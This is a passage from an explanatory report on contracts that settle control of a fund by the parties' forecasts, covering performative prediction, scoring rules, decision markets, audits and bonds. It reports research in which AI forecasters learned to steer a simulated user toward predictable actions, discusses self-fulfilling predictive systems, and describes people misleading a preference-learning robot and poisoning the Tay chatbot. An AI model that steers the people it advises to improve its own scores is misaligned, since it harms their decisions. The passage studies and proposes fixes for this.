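Ana now wants the clinic to open on time, as the beneficiaries do, but her incentive is too strong. With a quarter of the fund at stake, she values the opening at 20 units, when it is worth only 10 to the beneficiaries. If the clinic would otherwise open late, she would be willing to take 15 units' worth of staff time from the fund's other work to finish it on time. So a contract can make the beneficiaries worse off even if it leaves both trustees wanting the same event as the beneficiaries.

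An outside donor could act as the principal by promising an extra gift if the event happens. If both trustees value the gift at W units, Ana's stake in the event becomes W + 40s and Ben's becomes W − 40s. A large enough gift gives Ben a reason to help, but it adds the same amount to Ana's stake, so their stakes remain 80s units apart whatever the donor offers. The donor can therefore get both trustees to push the same way, which is useful if somebody wants the event to happen. For a neutral event such as a distant unemployment figure, the gift would only give them a new reason to interfere.

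Two governments that share a river could be in the same position as the trustees with the clinic. If both need the reservoir to be above a certain level by autumn, they can bet a modest amount of control on whether it will be, because the one betting against it would also suffer from a shortage. They have to agree, at least roughly, on how much the water is worth to each of them. A government with other, undisclosed supplies has a smaller natural stake than it appears to, and a reason not to admit it.

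Shi and colleagues extend their model to principals whose preferences are uncertain and to agents who can take only certain actions, and again find that the cost of alignment grows with the number of agents. For two trustees, the limits on actions are more helpful than the uncertainty about preferences. If Ben cannot delay the clinic, the contract does not need to limit his stake to protect it, and the drafter can choose the share by considering only Ana's overspending.

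## Handling forecasts that change the event by being published or acted on

A forecaster who has no direct control over when a clinic opens may still influence the date by publishing a forecast. If a respected forecaster publicly predicts that the clinic will open late, nurses may take jobs elsewhere, which makes a late opening more likely. The forecaster may only have to publish a number, while trustees who influence an event directly have to spend money or effort.

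A *performative prediction* is a forecast that changes the probability of the event it is about. The machine-learning researchers Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. Some forecasts help fulfill themselves, as when a forecast of inflation makes people buy early, which pushes prices up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example of a forecast that defeats itself, in which a driving route becomes congested because so many people heard it would be the fastest.

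When a forecast affects the event it predicts, it is not obvious what counts as an honest forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the idea of a *fixed point*, a forecast that matches the forecaster's belief about the event once the forecast has been made. For example, a forecast of 60% is a fixed point if the forecaster believes the probability is 60% given that everyone has heard the forecast. People can rely on a fixed point when they make plans, but not on a 60% forecast from someone who privately expects 80%.

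### A case where honesty scores worse

Suppose the trustees' fund launches an appeal, and donors give more readily when they expect it to succeed. The trustees hire a forecaster, Nora, to publish the probability that the appeal will meet its target. If she publishes r, the actual probability becomes 0.3 + 0.6r. The only fixed point is 0.75, since 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75.

The trustees pay Nora by the quadratic rule without its constant 1, so she loses (1 − r)² if the appeal meets its target and r² if it does not. Boeken and colleagues point out that if the actual probability is q, the expected loss under this rule is the sum of q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is, and (q − r)², which measures how inaccurate the forecast is.

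| Nora's report | Probability it produces | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 | −0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.1 |

Nora does best to report that success is certain. Her report is slightly wrong, because the probability is then only 0.9, but it makes the event much easier to predict, which reduces her loss by more than the inaccuracy adds. The rule works as intended for a forecaster who cannot affect the event, because she can reduce her loss only by being more accurate.

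The trustees may be glad that the appeal is now more likely to succeed, but they were lucky. If donors were more pessimistic and the probability were 0.1 + 0.6r, the honest forecast would be 0.25, and Nora would do best to report 0, which would cut the chance of success to 0.1. She gains by making the likelier outcome even more likely, whether or not anyone wants it. If control of the fund depended on the original appeal, her report of 1 would raise Ana's chance of winning by 0.15, which is worth 6 units to Ana, although Nora may not care who wins.

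Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) makes the argument informally. A company builds a machine that only predicts, and its staff begin to worry that the best-scoring predictions will be the ones that make themselves come true. This can happen without anyone planning it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways a predictive AI system could come to behave like this, including competition that favors whichever system has the best record. Similarly, if the trustees kept rehiring whichever human forecaster had scored best, they would tend to end up with someone whose bold forecasts had moved donors, even if that person sincerely believed in them.

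### What a better scoring rule can achieve

Other scoring rules have the same problem as the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, which has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, Nora would stop short of certainty, but she would still report about 95% and raise the probability to 87%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some case, even where there is only one fixed point and the event responds only weakly to the forecast. They also show that if the relationship between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, the best report short of certainty is almost never a fixed point.

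They can limit the size of the error, however. Call the forecaster's *influence* the most that the event's probability can change per unit of change in the report, which is 0.6 for Nora. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the gap between the best report and the actual probability is at most

influence × distance of the report from one half.

If Nora's influence were 0.2 and the honest forecast were still 0.75, she would report 0.83 and the probability would be 0.77. The gap between the two, 0.067 before rounding, equals the formula's limit. A forecaster therefore does little harm if her influence is small, and very little harm if her best report is close to 50%.

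For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the trustees can make this gap as small as they like if they know a limit on the forecaster's influence. The gap depends on how much the forecaster gains from shifting the event compared with what she loses by misreporting. An exponential rule can make that loss large relative to the gain at every probability. With a rule designed to keep the gap to one percentage point, Nora would report 77.5% and the probability would be 76.5%.

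Under that rule, a small misreport costs Nora about 22,000 times as much near two thirds as near one half. If the trustees offered her enough to make her care about accuracy near one half, they could not afford to pay her near two thirds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has similarly uneven payments, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the trustees demand more accuracy. The guarantee is reassuring in theory, but trustees with a limited budget would probably do better to reduce Nora's influence.

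With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule, even an impractical one, can remove the error in the worst case. When the forecaster's influence is small, that error is at least proportional to the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes under the quadratic rule. The distance between the best report and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10, where 0 would mean a perfectly accurate report. The simulated relationships were all linear, so these figures may not carry over to real donors or voters. Still, a drafter who has to use a forecast that people will react to has a good reason to ask a yes-or-no question.

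### When there are several honest forecasts

Even an honest forecaster may have to choose between very different forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run. Its readers withdraw their money if they expect others to do so, and under the example's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate.

Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes its probability about 95%. The exponential rule would bring her report close to a fixed point, but she would still prefer either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on how the rule is set up. A rule that favors the highest would reward an accurate forecast of 90%, even though an equally accurate forecast of 10% would have kept the bank fairly safe. Depositors need the forecaster to prefer the safer outcome, but payment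 for accuracy alone gives her no reason to.

One way to remove this preference is to stop the forecaster from optimizing over the effects of her report. Suppose the fund runs an appeal every month, and Nora announces the success rate that her previous forecast produced. If she starts at 50%, she moves to 60%, then 66%, then about 70%, and approaches 75%. With the bank, the same procedure leads to 10% if she starts below 60% and to 90% if she starts above it. Nora no longer selects the forecast for its score, but the starting point can now determine where her forecasts settle, so somebody should choose it with care.

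A large prediction market can have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has only a small weight, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point, because no single trader can move the price far enough to change the event much. This result doesn't carry over to a contract between two trustees, which lacks the many small traders it depends on.

Forecasters can draw the wrong lessons from past forecasts if those forecasts changed people's behavior. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study predictions that affect both the people a forecaster has data on and the wider population. They find a general trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the data fulfill the prediction and everyone else does the opposite. For example, Nora might check her forecasts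 against the fund's regular donors, who read its newsletter and respond with enthusiasm, and never find out that the same forecasts make new donors think their money isn't needed.

### Audits and repeated trials

The trustees could also check Nora's work and fine her for misreporting. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert who is more likely to fail an audit the further the forecast is from the truth. Suppose the chance that auditors catch Nora equals the square of the distance between her report and 0.75. A fine of 1 point lowers her best report from 100% to about 94%, and a fine of 5 points lowers it to about 78%, but no fine lowers it all the way to 75%. Chan proves that under a strictly proper scoring rule, no fine makes the honest report exactly optimal unless the true probability is 0, one half or 1. This is because a tiny exaggeration from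 the honest report adds almost nothing to the expected fine but still brings a gain from the scoring rule.

Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule and paying a flat fee, while keeping the audits and fines. Nora's report then affects only her chance of a fine, so she does best to report 75%. The solution is simple, but it assumes that auditors are more likely to object the further her report is from the right answer, so they must have some idea of that answer. Chan acknowledges that a wrong forecast may look just as plausible as a correct one. Auditors who read Nora's working notes might still catch her if she wrote 75% there and published 100%. A flat fee also gives her little reason to investigate donors' intentions.

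Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the inaccuracy and leaving out the unpredictability. This requires several comparable cases. If Nora publishes the same forecast r in n similar towns and a fraction p̂ of their appeals succeed, the trustees can charge her

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in p̂, so on average the charge equals the square of her actual error. The average charge would be 0.01 for a report of 1 and zero for a report of 0.75, which reverses the ranking in the table. The method works with as few as two towns, although individual charges will then vary a lot. It does not favor one fixed point over another, and it does not work for events that happen only once, which most control contracts would settle on.

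### Forecasts that guide a decision

A forecast can change an event when somebody uses it to make a decision. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% brings the extra care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or lower leaves it at 90%. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, but then the patients do not get the extra care and still have a 90% chance of dying.

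The hospital can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one for a patient who receives the extra care and one for a patient who doesn't. The honest answers are 20% and 90%, and neither depends on what the forecaster says. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome. If nurses also gave up on patients after reading a gloomy forecast, the two forecasts would have to specify the nurses' behavior as well as the extra care. Hudson makes a similar point about a diner who asks which restaurant to choose but not which dish, since the forecaster could still influence what the diner orders.

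But conditional forecasts create a new reason to lie, because the hospital can check only one of the two forecasts. If the forecaster is honest, the patient receives the extra care, and the forecaster's expected loss under the quadratic rule is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If he instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds that care and never tests his claim. He is then scored only on his accurate forecast of 90% without extra care, and his expected loss is 0.09.

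Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker takes the best action. Such a rule gives a higher expected score for predictable outcomes, and an action with a predictable outcome may be a bad one.

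Markets have the same weakness. Hanson had suggested running a separate market on each possible action and canceling the trades in markets for actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company using such markets to choose between solar and wind power. The market forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, the solar market will be void, and she will earn nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company will choose solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she will expect to earn 2/9 of a point for her correction.

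### Randomizing the decision

Chen and colleagues show that the company can restore honesty by taking every action with some positive probability and dividing each score by the probability of the action it took. Suppose the company chooses the apparently better option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If the expert is honest, the company has a 5% chance of choosing solar and multiplies her score by 20 if it does, so her correction again earns 2/9 of a point on average. If she lies about wind, she still expects 2/9 of a point from solar, but the company now has a 5% chance of choosing wind and testing her lie. That score is also multiplied by 20, so she loses 0.32 of a point on average by lying and does better to tell the truth.

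This method gives the company honest forecasts for every option, but the company must sometimes take the option it thinks is worse. The hospital would have to withhold care at random from patients who needed it. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to this. If the forecaster expects the hospital to back out when the lottery picks the worse option, he again has an incentive to lie. The hospital could make the chance of withholding care very small, but if it were one in a thousand, the hospital would have to multiply the score by a thousand.

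Ana and Ben could more easily tolerate a lottery between their two spending plans. If one plan would do 105 units of good and the other 55, a 5% chance of choosing the worse one reduces the expected benefit by 2.5 units. That loss may be worth accepting if a bad forecast would otherwise lead them to choose the worse plan.

### Paying the adviser in shares

The company could avoid the lottery by asking for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action, which the decision-maker always takes. They prove that payments can give the expert a strict incentive to report honestly which action is best and what its expected value is, but nothing else about what follows. An expert who was also paid for predicting the details might recommend an action because its outcome is easy to predict. In their example, a good action leads to one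 of several equally likely outcomes and a bad one leads to a single certain outcome, so an expert paid under the quadratic rule prefers to recommend the bad one.

The payment resembles selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 for every unit of good the project does, and each additional share costs $1 more than the last. An expert who expects 60 units will keep buying until a share costs $60, which reveals his estimate, and he expects to make a profit of about $1,800. If he recommended an action that he expected to do only 40 units of good, he would stop at $40 and expect to make about $800, so he recommends the better action.

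Boeken and colleagues show that the decision-maker can learn more if she knows that the options differ by at least a certain amount. Suppose a hospital knows that the survival rates of any two treatments differ by more than 10 percentage points. It could give an adviser 1 point if the patient survives, plus up to 0.1 for an accurate forecast. The accuracy reward is too small to make a worse treatment attractive, so the adviser will recommend the best one and forecast its result honestly.

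Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, none can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, much as under principal-aligned rules. They also find that, as a consequence, the decision-maker cannot in general pay experts according to how much they changed her mind, so she may have to pay some whose information turned out to be useless.

The ban on profiting from failure matters for a control contract. Suppose Ana and Ben bet control of the fund on whether Ana's pilot will succeed, and also use their declared probabilities to decide whether to expand the pilot. Ben wins if it fails, so his probability is not safe advice about expanding it. The trustees should get that advice from somebody else or make the decision before the bet.

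Paying in shares also requires someone to measure how much good the project did. That is fairly easy for a company that only wants profit and harder for a charity.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes getting honest conditional forecasts without a lottery or a measure of the good done. The decision-maker hires at least two forecasters and pays each one his score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. If the chosen action makes the outcome easier to predict, everyone's score improves by the same amount and nobody gains.

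The decision-maker also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree, and one of Hudson's rules is to believe the most favorable forecast for each action. Suppose one forecaster tells the hospital that extra care would bring a 95% risk of death, while the other honestly says 20%. The hospital believes the 20% and provides the care. The liar's forecast was off by 0.75, so under the quadratic rule he expects to lose 0.75², or about 0.56 points, to his rival. If both tell the same lie, the patient does not get the extra care and neither forecaster gains anything. This shared lie is not stable, because either forecaster could switch to the truth and expect to gain about 0.56 points from the other.

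Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action that is best for her, and everyone forecasts its outcome honestly. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Forecasters gain nothing by being honest about the actions not taken, although a rival could exploit a big enough lie. To get reliable forecasts for several actions, the decision-maker can randomize among only those she finds acceptable, instead of having to include disastrous ones.

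She may not want to ignore the less favorable forecasts. With two forecasters, she can usually average their forecasts instead. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough to expose the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) shows that averaging still works if groups of forecasters can change their reports together.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small AI models that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, who then chose one. With ordinary training, the models learned to steer the user toward predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reversed the steering in models that had already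 learned it. The experiments simulated the world with a randomly generated network, so they confirm that the idea works in training but don't show that it would work on real decisions.

The proof depends on the assumption that all the forecasters know the same truth. Suppose two forecasters both know that wind has a 50% chance of making a profit. One also knows that solar's chance is 40%, while the other thinks it is 20%. If both are honest, the company chooses wind and neither gains. But if the better-informed forecaster claims that solar has a 51% chance, the company believes her and chooses solar. Her forecast is off by 0.11 and her rival's by 0.20. Squaring these errors gives about 0.012 and 0.04, so she expects to gain about 0.028 points. She steers the company to the worse option because she knows more about it than her rival does. Hudson names the assumption of shared knowledge as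 the main one to relax. In some of the experiments, the competing forecasts differed slightly because the training randomly switched off parts of the model. This did not lead to dishonesty, but small random differences are a milder test than real differences in expertise.

Zero-sum pay also fails to make forecasters indifferent to the decision if they already have a stake in it. Two forecasters cannot increase their combined pay by colluding, but both might own shares in a solar company that would gain from a particular decision.

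The company could instead split the work between two experts. One recommends an action and receives shares in the result. The other forecasts what will happen if the company follows the recommendation, and is paid by an ordinary scoring rule. The forecaster has no say in the choice, so he has no reason to distort it, and the two experts need not know the same things. This arrangement seems better when somebody can measure the result well enough to base payment on it. Hudson's method is more attractive when the decision-maker can recognize a good prospect but would struggle to quantify it.

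Ana and Ben cannot serve as the competing forecasters because they disagree about the facts and each cares who runs the fund. They could hire two outsiders with access to the same records.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

The experts in most of these models care only about their pay. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies an expert who also benefits from the decision. Their example is a health agency that uses a prediction market to decide how many flu vaccines to buy. A vaccine maker may know a lot about the coming season, but it also earns more if the market predicts a bad one.

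In one model, the interested party trades once and somebody else trades after it. If everyone knows about the party's interest, other traders can sometimes still learn what it knows. For example, a company with evidence of a bad season may be able to prove it by pushing the price higher than the evidence justifies, because a company without such evidence would not be willing to take the loss. There are also equilibria in which the company trades the same way whatever it knows, and others learn less. If others are unsure whether the company has an interest, and that interest would be large, they cannot learn everything the company knows. Disclosing the interest therefore helps, even when the conflict of interest remains.

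People do try to sway decisions through forecasts. Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, a party emailed its members encouraging them to buy its contracts in a betting market, hoping the price would influence voters. The price moved only temporarily. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson and others, half the traders received extra pay for high prices, but the prices remained accurate because the other traders bet against them. Ana cannot count on that protection, because only Ben could bet against her.

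### Testing whether the announced odds matter

To check whether announcing a forecast could change the event, a drafter can imagine two announcements, one giving the event a probability of 10% and the other 90%, and ask who would behave differently depending on which they heard. Nobody would change their behavior because two trustees of a charity forecast next December's national unemployment rate, though people would respond to a central bank's forecast. Donors would respond to a forecast about the appeal.

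The drafter should also ask how much the change would matter. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) recommends judging a predictive model by both how strongly it can change its environment and how serious the change would be. The trustees can roughly measure the combined effect by multiplying the largest possible shift in probability by the 40 units at stake. Nora's forecast could move the appeal's chances by up to 0.6, which is worth 24 units to the trustee it favors. A shift of at most 0.01 would be worth only 0.4 units, and the trustees can probably ignore a forecast with that little effect.

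What to do next depends on who reacts:

- **The public.** The trustees can seal their declared probabilities until the event is over. The contract needs the numbers, but donors don't.
- **Someone making a decision.** The trustees should keep their odds away from that person, who can get advice from forecasters with nothing riding on the bet.
- **The trustees themselves.** If Ben works harder against the event after seeing how confident Ana is, he is steering by deeds, and the drafter should include his efforts in the steering threshold.

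Sealing the numbers won't keep Ana from telling donors that she is sure the appeal will succeed. Donors may give her word more weight if they know she has staked control of the fund on it, so the contract should require both trustees to keep the bet itself confidential until it settles. If they can't, because the fund has to publish its agreements or too many people already know, they should bet on an event whose outcome doesn't depend on what donors believe.

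## Keeping the contract sound while the parties go on acting

Keeping the bet confidential stops strangers from reacting to it, but Ana and Ben will still hire staff, run projects and meet officials before it settles. Critch and Russell left this case, in which the parties keep some active control after signing, to future work.

Businesses already face this problem with *earnouts*. When the buyer and seller of a company disagree about its prospects, they often agree that the buyer will make an extra payment only if the company reaches certain targets. An earnout is therefore a belief-contingent contract. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (2026) explains that the seller bears the risk of missing the target, while the buyer typically takes over operations before the contract settles. The seller may then accuse the buyer of holding the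 company back to avoid paying.

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a start-up that made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash and an earnout. Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) puts the earnout at up to $2.35 billion, depending on regulatory milestones. Auris's robots reached none of them after the US Food and Drug Administration changed how some robots had to obtain clearance. The former stockholders sued, and a Delaware court awarded them more than $1 billion. According to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, the court held that Johnson & Johnson had fraudulently induced Auris to sign and had then failed to make the commercially reasonable efforts it had promised. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld most of that decision in January 2026. Because a regulator's decision and a buyer's neglect can both lead to a missed milestone, it took a trial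 to distinguish their effects.

In *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026) read the ruling as a sign that Delaware courts hold parties to the terms they wrote. A drafter should therefore write the safeguards into the contract instead of hoping a court will supply them.

Published law and theorems support some of these safeguards: the rules on interfering with a condition, the results on agents that serve several people, and the payment rules for people who forecast their own work. The other safeguards rest on untested reasoning from the trustees' invented numbers. These include scoring forecasts by what the parties did, the bonds, and the treatment of staged control and breach.

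### Betting on a fact that is already fixed

Bettors can't influence an event that has already happened, so Critch and Russell's bet on Michael Jackson's birth year is safe. The trustees can look for similar facts closer to their own disagreement. Suppose the fund tried Ana's method in a few dozen villages two years ago and stored samples of their drinking water, which nobody has tested. If the samples distinguish between the two plans as well as the pilot would, a bet on them is worth the same 97.6 units to Ana and 93.6 to Ben, and neither can change whether the water was clean.

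Ana and Ben can still tamper with the evidence. Swapping the samples to turn a loss into a win is worth 12 units to Ana and 21 to Ben. Someone with no stake should therefore take custody of the samples before the trustees sign, and keep a second set somewhere else. Counting missing samples as dirty would give Ben a reason to lose them, and counting them as clean would give Ana one.

Ana may also know the answer already, since her staff worked in those villages. The trustees could list twenty sets of untested records and draw one by lot after signing, so that secretly looking at one set would help only one time in twenty. This doesn't work if Ana has seen all twenty.

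The trustees should bet on what the samples contain rather than on whether anybody finds contamination by June, because either trustee could help or obstruct the search.

The main difficulty is that such facts are scarce. If old records show whose plan is better, someone has usually read them already, and the records may be why the trustees disagree.

### Scoring forecasts by what the parties did

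When the trustees have to bet on future events, they can try to discount their own efforts to bring those events about. In Critch and Russell's theorem, a party gains weight by giving a high probability to what the agent observes, given the agent's own acts. The natural extension is to include the parties' acts too. Before signing, Ana and Ben would each declare how likely the event is if nobody interferes, and how likely after each act either might take. The agent would then update their weights using the probabilities that apply to what it saw them do.

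Suppose the trustees start with equal weights, and each directs a share of the fund equal to their weight. Ana then acts to make the event more likely, which raises her probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and should raise Ben's from 0.3 to 0.49. The table shows what she expects before subtracting the cost of her action.

| | Ana's share if the event happens | Ana's share if it does not | Units Ana expects |
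|---|---|---|---|
| Ana does not push | 73% | 22% | 85.1 |
| Ana pushes and nobody sees | 73% | 22% | 87.1 |
| The agent sees, and the trustees had agreed on the effect | 65% | 16% | 84.0 |
| The agent sees, but Ben had declared that a push would do nothing | 75% | 12.5% | 87.5 |

If the trustees agreed on the effect, a visible push makes the event less surprising to Ben, so Ana gains less weight from it. She ends up about a unit worse off even if the push costs nothing.

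The last row shows why the trustees need an agreed causal model. If Ben has declared that pushing does nothing, he and Ana have in effect made a second bet on whether it works, and Ana can win that bet by pushing. The method also fails for acts that nobody sees or that nobody thought to list.

This safeguard does not work with the trustees' original all-or-nothing terms. Whoever has more weight gets the whole fund, and Ana still has 65% of the weight after a visible push and the event, so the push is worth the usual 4 units to her. To use the safeguard, the trustees would have to accept graded shares, which reduce Ana's gain over an even split from 12 units to 5 and Ben's from 8 to 5. Also, no theorem shows that the extended rule is Pareto optimal, because the parties choose their acts after reading it.

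### Voiding the bet if somebody steers

A simpler clause cancels the bet and splits the fund evenly if auditors find steering. Suppose a push costs 1 unit and adds 0.1 to a trustee's chance of winning, and auditors catch it 30% of the time. If her chance of winning was p, steering changes what she expects by

0.7 × [60 + 40(p + 0.1)] + 0.3 × 80 − 1 − (60 + 40p) = 7.8 − 12p.

When they sign, Ana puts her chance of winning at 80% and Ben puts his at 70%, so the clause deters both. But anyone whose chance falls below 65% gains by steering, and bad news can easily push one of them below that. A trustee who is certain to lose would even want the auditors to catch her, because she could bribe an official clumsily, get caught, and end up with 80 units instead of 60.

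Contract law has a better rule. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of an intergovernmental institute's model rules for commercial contracts, provides that a party who prevents or brings about a condition in bad faith may not rely on the result. In one of its examples, a company's contract with a sales agent will end if the agent sells less than €1 million by a certain date. If the company finds another agent on better terms and so withholds supplies to make the first one miss the target, it may not treat the contract as over. The German Civil Code's *Title 4. Conditions and specification of time* has a similar effect. It treats a condition as satisfied if the party who would lose by it prevents it in bad faith, and as unsatisfied if the party who would benefit brings it about in bad faith.

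This would mean that any trustee the auditors catch steering loses the bet. A losing trustee would then gain nothing from a clumsy bribe. With 60 in place of 80, the formula gives 1.8 − 12p, so steering pays only for a trustee whose chance of winning is below 15%.

However, forfeiture increases the reward for framing the other side. If Ben is about to lose, planting evidence that Ana paid an official would gain him 20 units under the voiding clause and 40 under forfeiture. If the fund instead went to the outside charity, which each trustee values at 60 units, whenever the auditors found steering by anyone, a losing trustee would gain nothing by confessing or by framing the winner. This clause would deter steering as effectively as forfeiture does. But the losing trustee could still use it to deprive the winner of control while losing almost nothing herself. That risk may be tolerable between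 trustees who share a goal, but hostile governments should not accept it.

The law's test of good faith is hard to apply to Ana, who sincerely believes that her winning would help the beneficiaries. UNIDROIT's rule also does not require a party to make every reasonable effort to bring about a condition. Nossaman's *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn Outs* (2026) contrasts the Johnson & Johnson case, where the court examined the limits of an implied duty of good faith, with a 2026 case against the company Krafton, where the court enforced express terms about who controlled operations. The trustees should likewise list the acts they forbid. If they bet on stored water samples, they should name the laboratory's report as the settling event, because UNIDROIT's rules cover only future events.

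### Audits and bonds

Forfeiture does little to deter a trustee who is almost certain to lose, because she has almost nothing left to forfeit. The trustees can deal with this by requiring bonds, deposits that a party loses if auditors catch it steering the outcome.

If steering gains a trustee 4 units and costs 1, and auditors catch it 30% of the time, it is unprofitable when 0.3 × penalty is more than 3. The penalty must then exceed 10 units. If auditors also accuse innocent trustees 5% of the time, steering raises the risk of a penalty by only 25 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 12 units.

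When the parties share values, a penalty of more than 10 units requires a large bond. If Ana's bond goes to Ben, he will spend it on the same beneficiaries, so she does not count all of it as lost. She thinks each hundredth of the fund does 1 unit of good in her hands and 0.6 in his, so she counts a loss of only 0.4 units for each hundredth she forfeits. Her bond must therefore be more than 25 hundredths, or a quarter, of the fund.

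Paying that bond to Ben would also give him 10 units for a successful false accusation. If it goes to the outside charity instead, Ana loses just as much and Ben gains nothing.

Ana cannot pay a bond out of a fund she has lost, so the money has to come from elsewhere or from a reserve the trustees set aside before they bet. A reserve reduces the stake. If each trustee sets aside slightly more than 15% of the fund as a bond and they bet the rest, neither gains by steering. Ana then expects about 88 units and Ben about 86, before they pay the auditors. If they bet the whole fund and both steer, they expect 90 and 86, so these bonds are not worthwhile.

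Bonds work better when a push does more harm. If a push does 3 units of harm, bonds of slightly more than 5% each are enough, and Ana expects about 91 units and Ben 87. Both do better than they would by tolerating the steering, which leaves Ana with 86 and Ben with 82, or by capping the stake, which leaves them with 89 and 86.

These results depend heavily on how often auditors catch steering, which is hard to estimate in advance. If a push looks like ordinary work and auditors catch it only 5% of the time, the penalty must exceed 60 units, so Ana would have to post more than one and a half times the value of the fund.

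### When control shifts in stages

In Critch and Russell's theorem, the agent settles a small bet between the parties with every observation. In the interview with Filan, Critch agreed that AI systems that reward people for what they know might also reward insider trading or fooling others. If the parties remain active, an early winner can also use the control she has gained to make her later forecasts come true.

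Suppose the trustees bet every year on who will direct the next tenth of the fund, with each win worth 4 units. Suppose a trustee's chance of winning the next bet is 0.6 higher if she is in charge than if the other trustee is. The first win then brings her 4 units directly, 0.6 × 4 through the second bet, 0.36 × 4 through the third, and so on, for a total of about 10 over ten years. She has two and a half times the incentive to steer the first event that she would have if control gave her no advantage. If being in charge raises her chance by only 0.2, the first win is worth about 5 units. The shifting weights add to the problem because they reward successful steering as if it were good forecasting.

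The trustees could instead collect all their forecasts and observe all the events before anyone takes control. Betting on ten events in one year can provide as much evidence as betting on one event in each of ten years, and no winner can use the fund to influence the other events. But the trustees have to find ten suitable events at once, and some questions take years to answer.

If control has to move in stages, the contract should limit what an interim winner may do. UNIDROIT's commentary describes a similar clause in company sales, which allows asset sales only in the ordinary course of business between signing and completion. The trustees could forbid an interim winner from dismissing the other's staff, selling assets or making long commitments. But strict limits would also prevent Ana from carrying out the plan she had won the right to pursue.

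### Giving the fund to the winner or to a shared agent

Ana could win the right to have her plan carried out without taking over the fund herself. A professional trustee, a company or an AI system could hold the fund for both of them and give more weight to whoever forecast better. Critch and Russell's examples of such agents include a security system that several companies or nations share.

The theorem accounts for the agent's acts but not for Ana's, and using a shared agent narrows this gap. However, the agent has to be able to carry out either plan well. If it does 5% less good than the winner would have done, Ana expects 87.4 units and Ben expects 83.6, which is still better than an even split. Both trustees will also have a reason to mislead the agent.

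*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this temptation in a model about what people want rather than what they believe. Several people first act for themselves while a robot watches. The robot infers their preferences from their actions, then tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs. A person can gain by exaggerating her likes or dislikes through her actions. The paper shows that, for a widely used family of learning methods, she can quickly compute her most effective misleading behavior, so the difficulty of the calculation won't prevent such manipulation. It compares this manipulation with what happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught Tay to include racist comments in its posts in less than a day.

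A person has less reason to exaggerate when the acts that the robot watches have real consequences for her. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if she cares enough about the direct results of her own acts, compared with the results of the robot's, she has no reason to mislead the robot, whatever rule it uses to combine people's behavior. In their other example, three people vote among three options. With no direct consequences, voters have a reason to misrepresent a third of the possible preferences. When the direct consequences matter as much as the outcome of the vote, that share falls to a ninth. A shared agent should therefore learn more from how Ana spends a small budget of her own than from what she tells it.

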